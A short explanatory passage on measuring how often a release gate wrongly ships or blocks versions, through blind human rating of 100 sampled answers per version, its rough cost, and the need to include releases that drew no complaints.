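A team can measure how often its gate releases a bad version or blocks a good one if it keeps the scores and answers of every version, including those it blocks. People then rate 100 random answers from each version without knowing the gate's decision. This costs at least $100 per version by Commey's estimate, and a sample of 100 will reveal only large mistakes. The team would also need to include releases that drew no complaints, because a regression that customers haven't noticed will not show up any other way.
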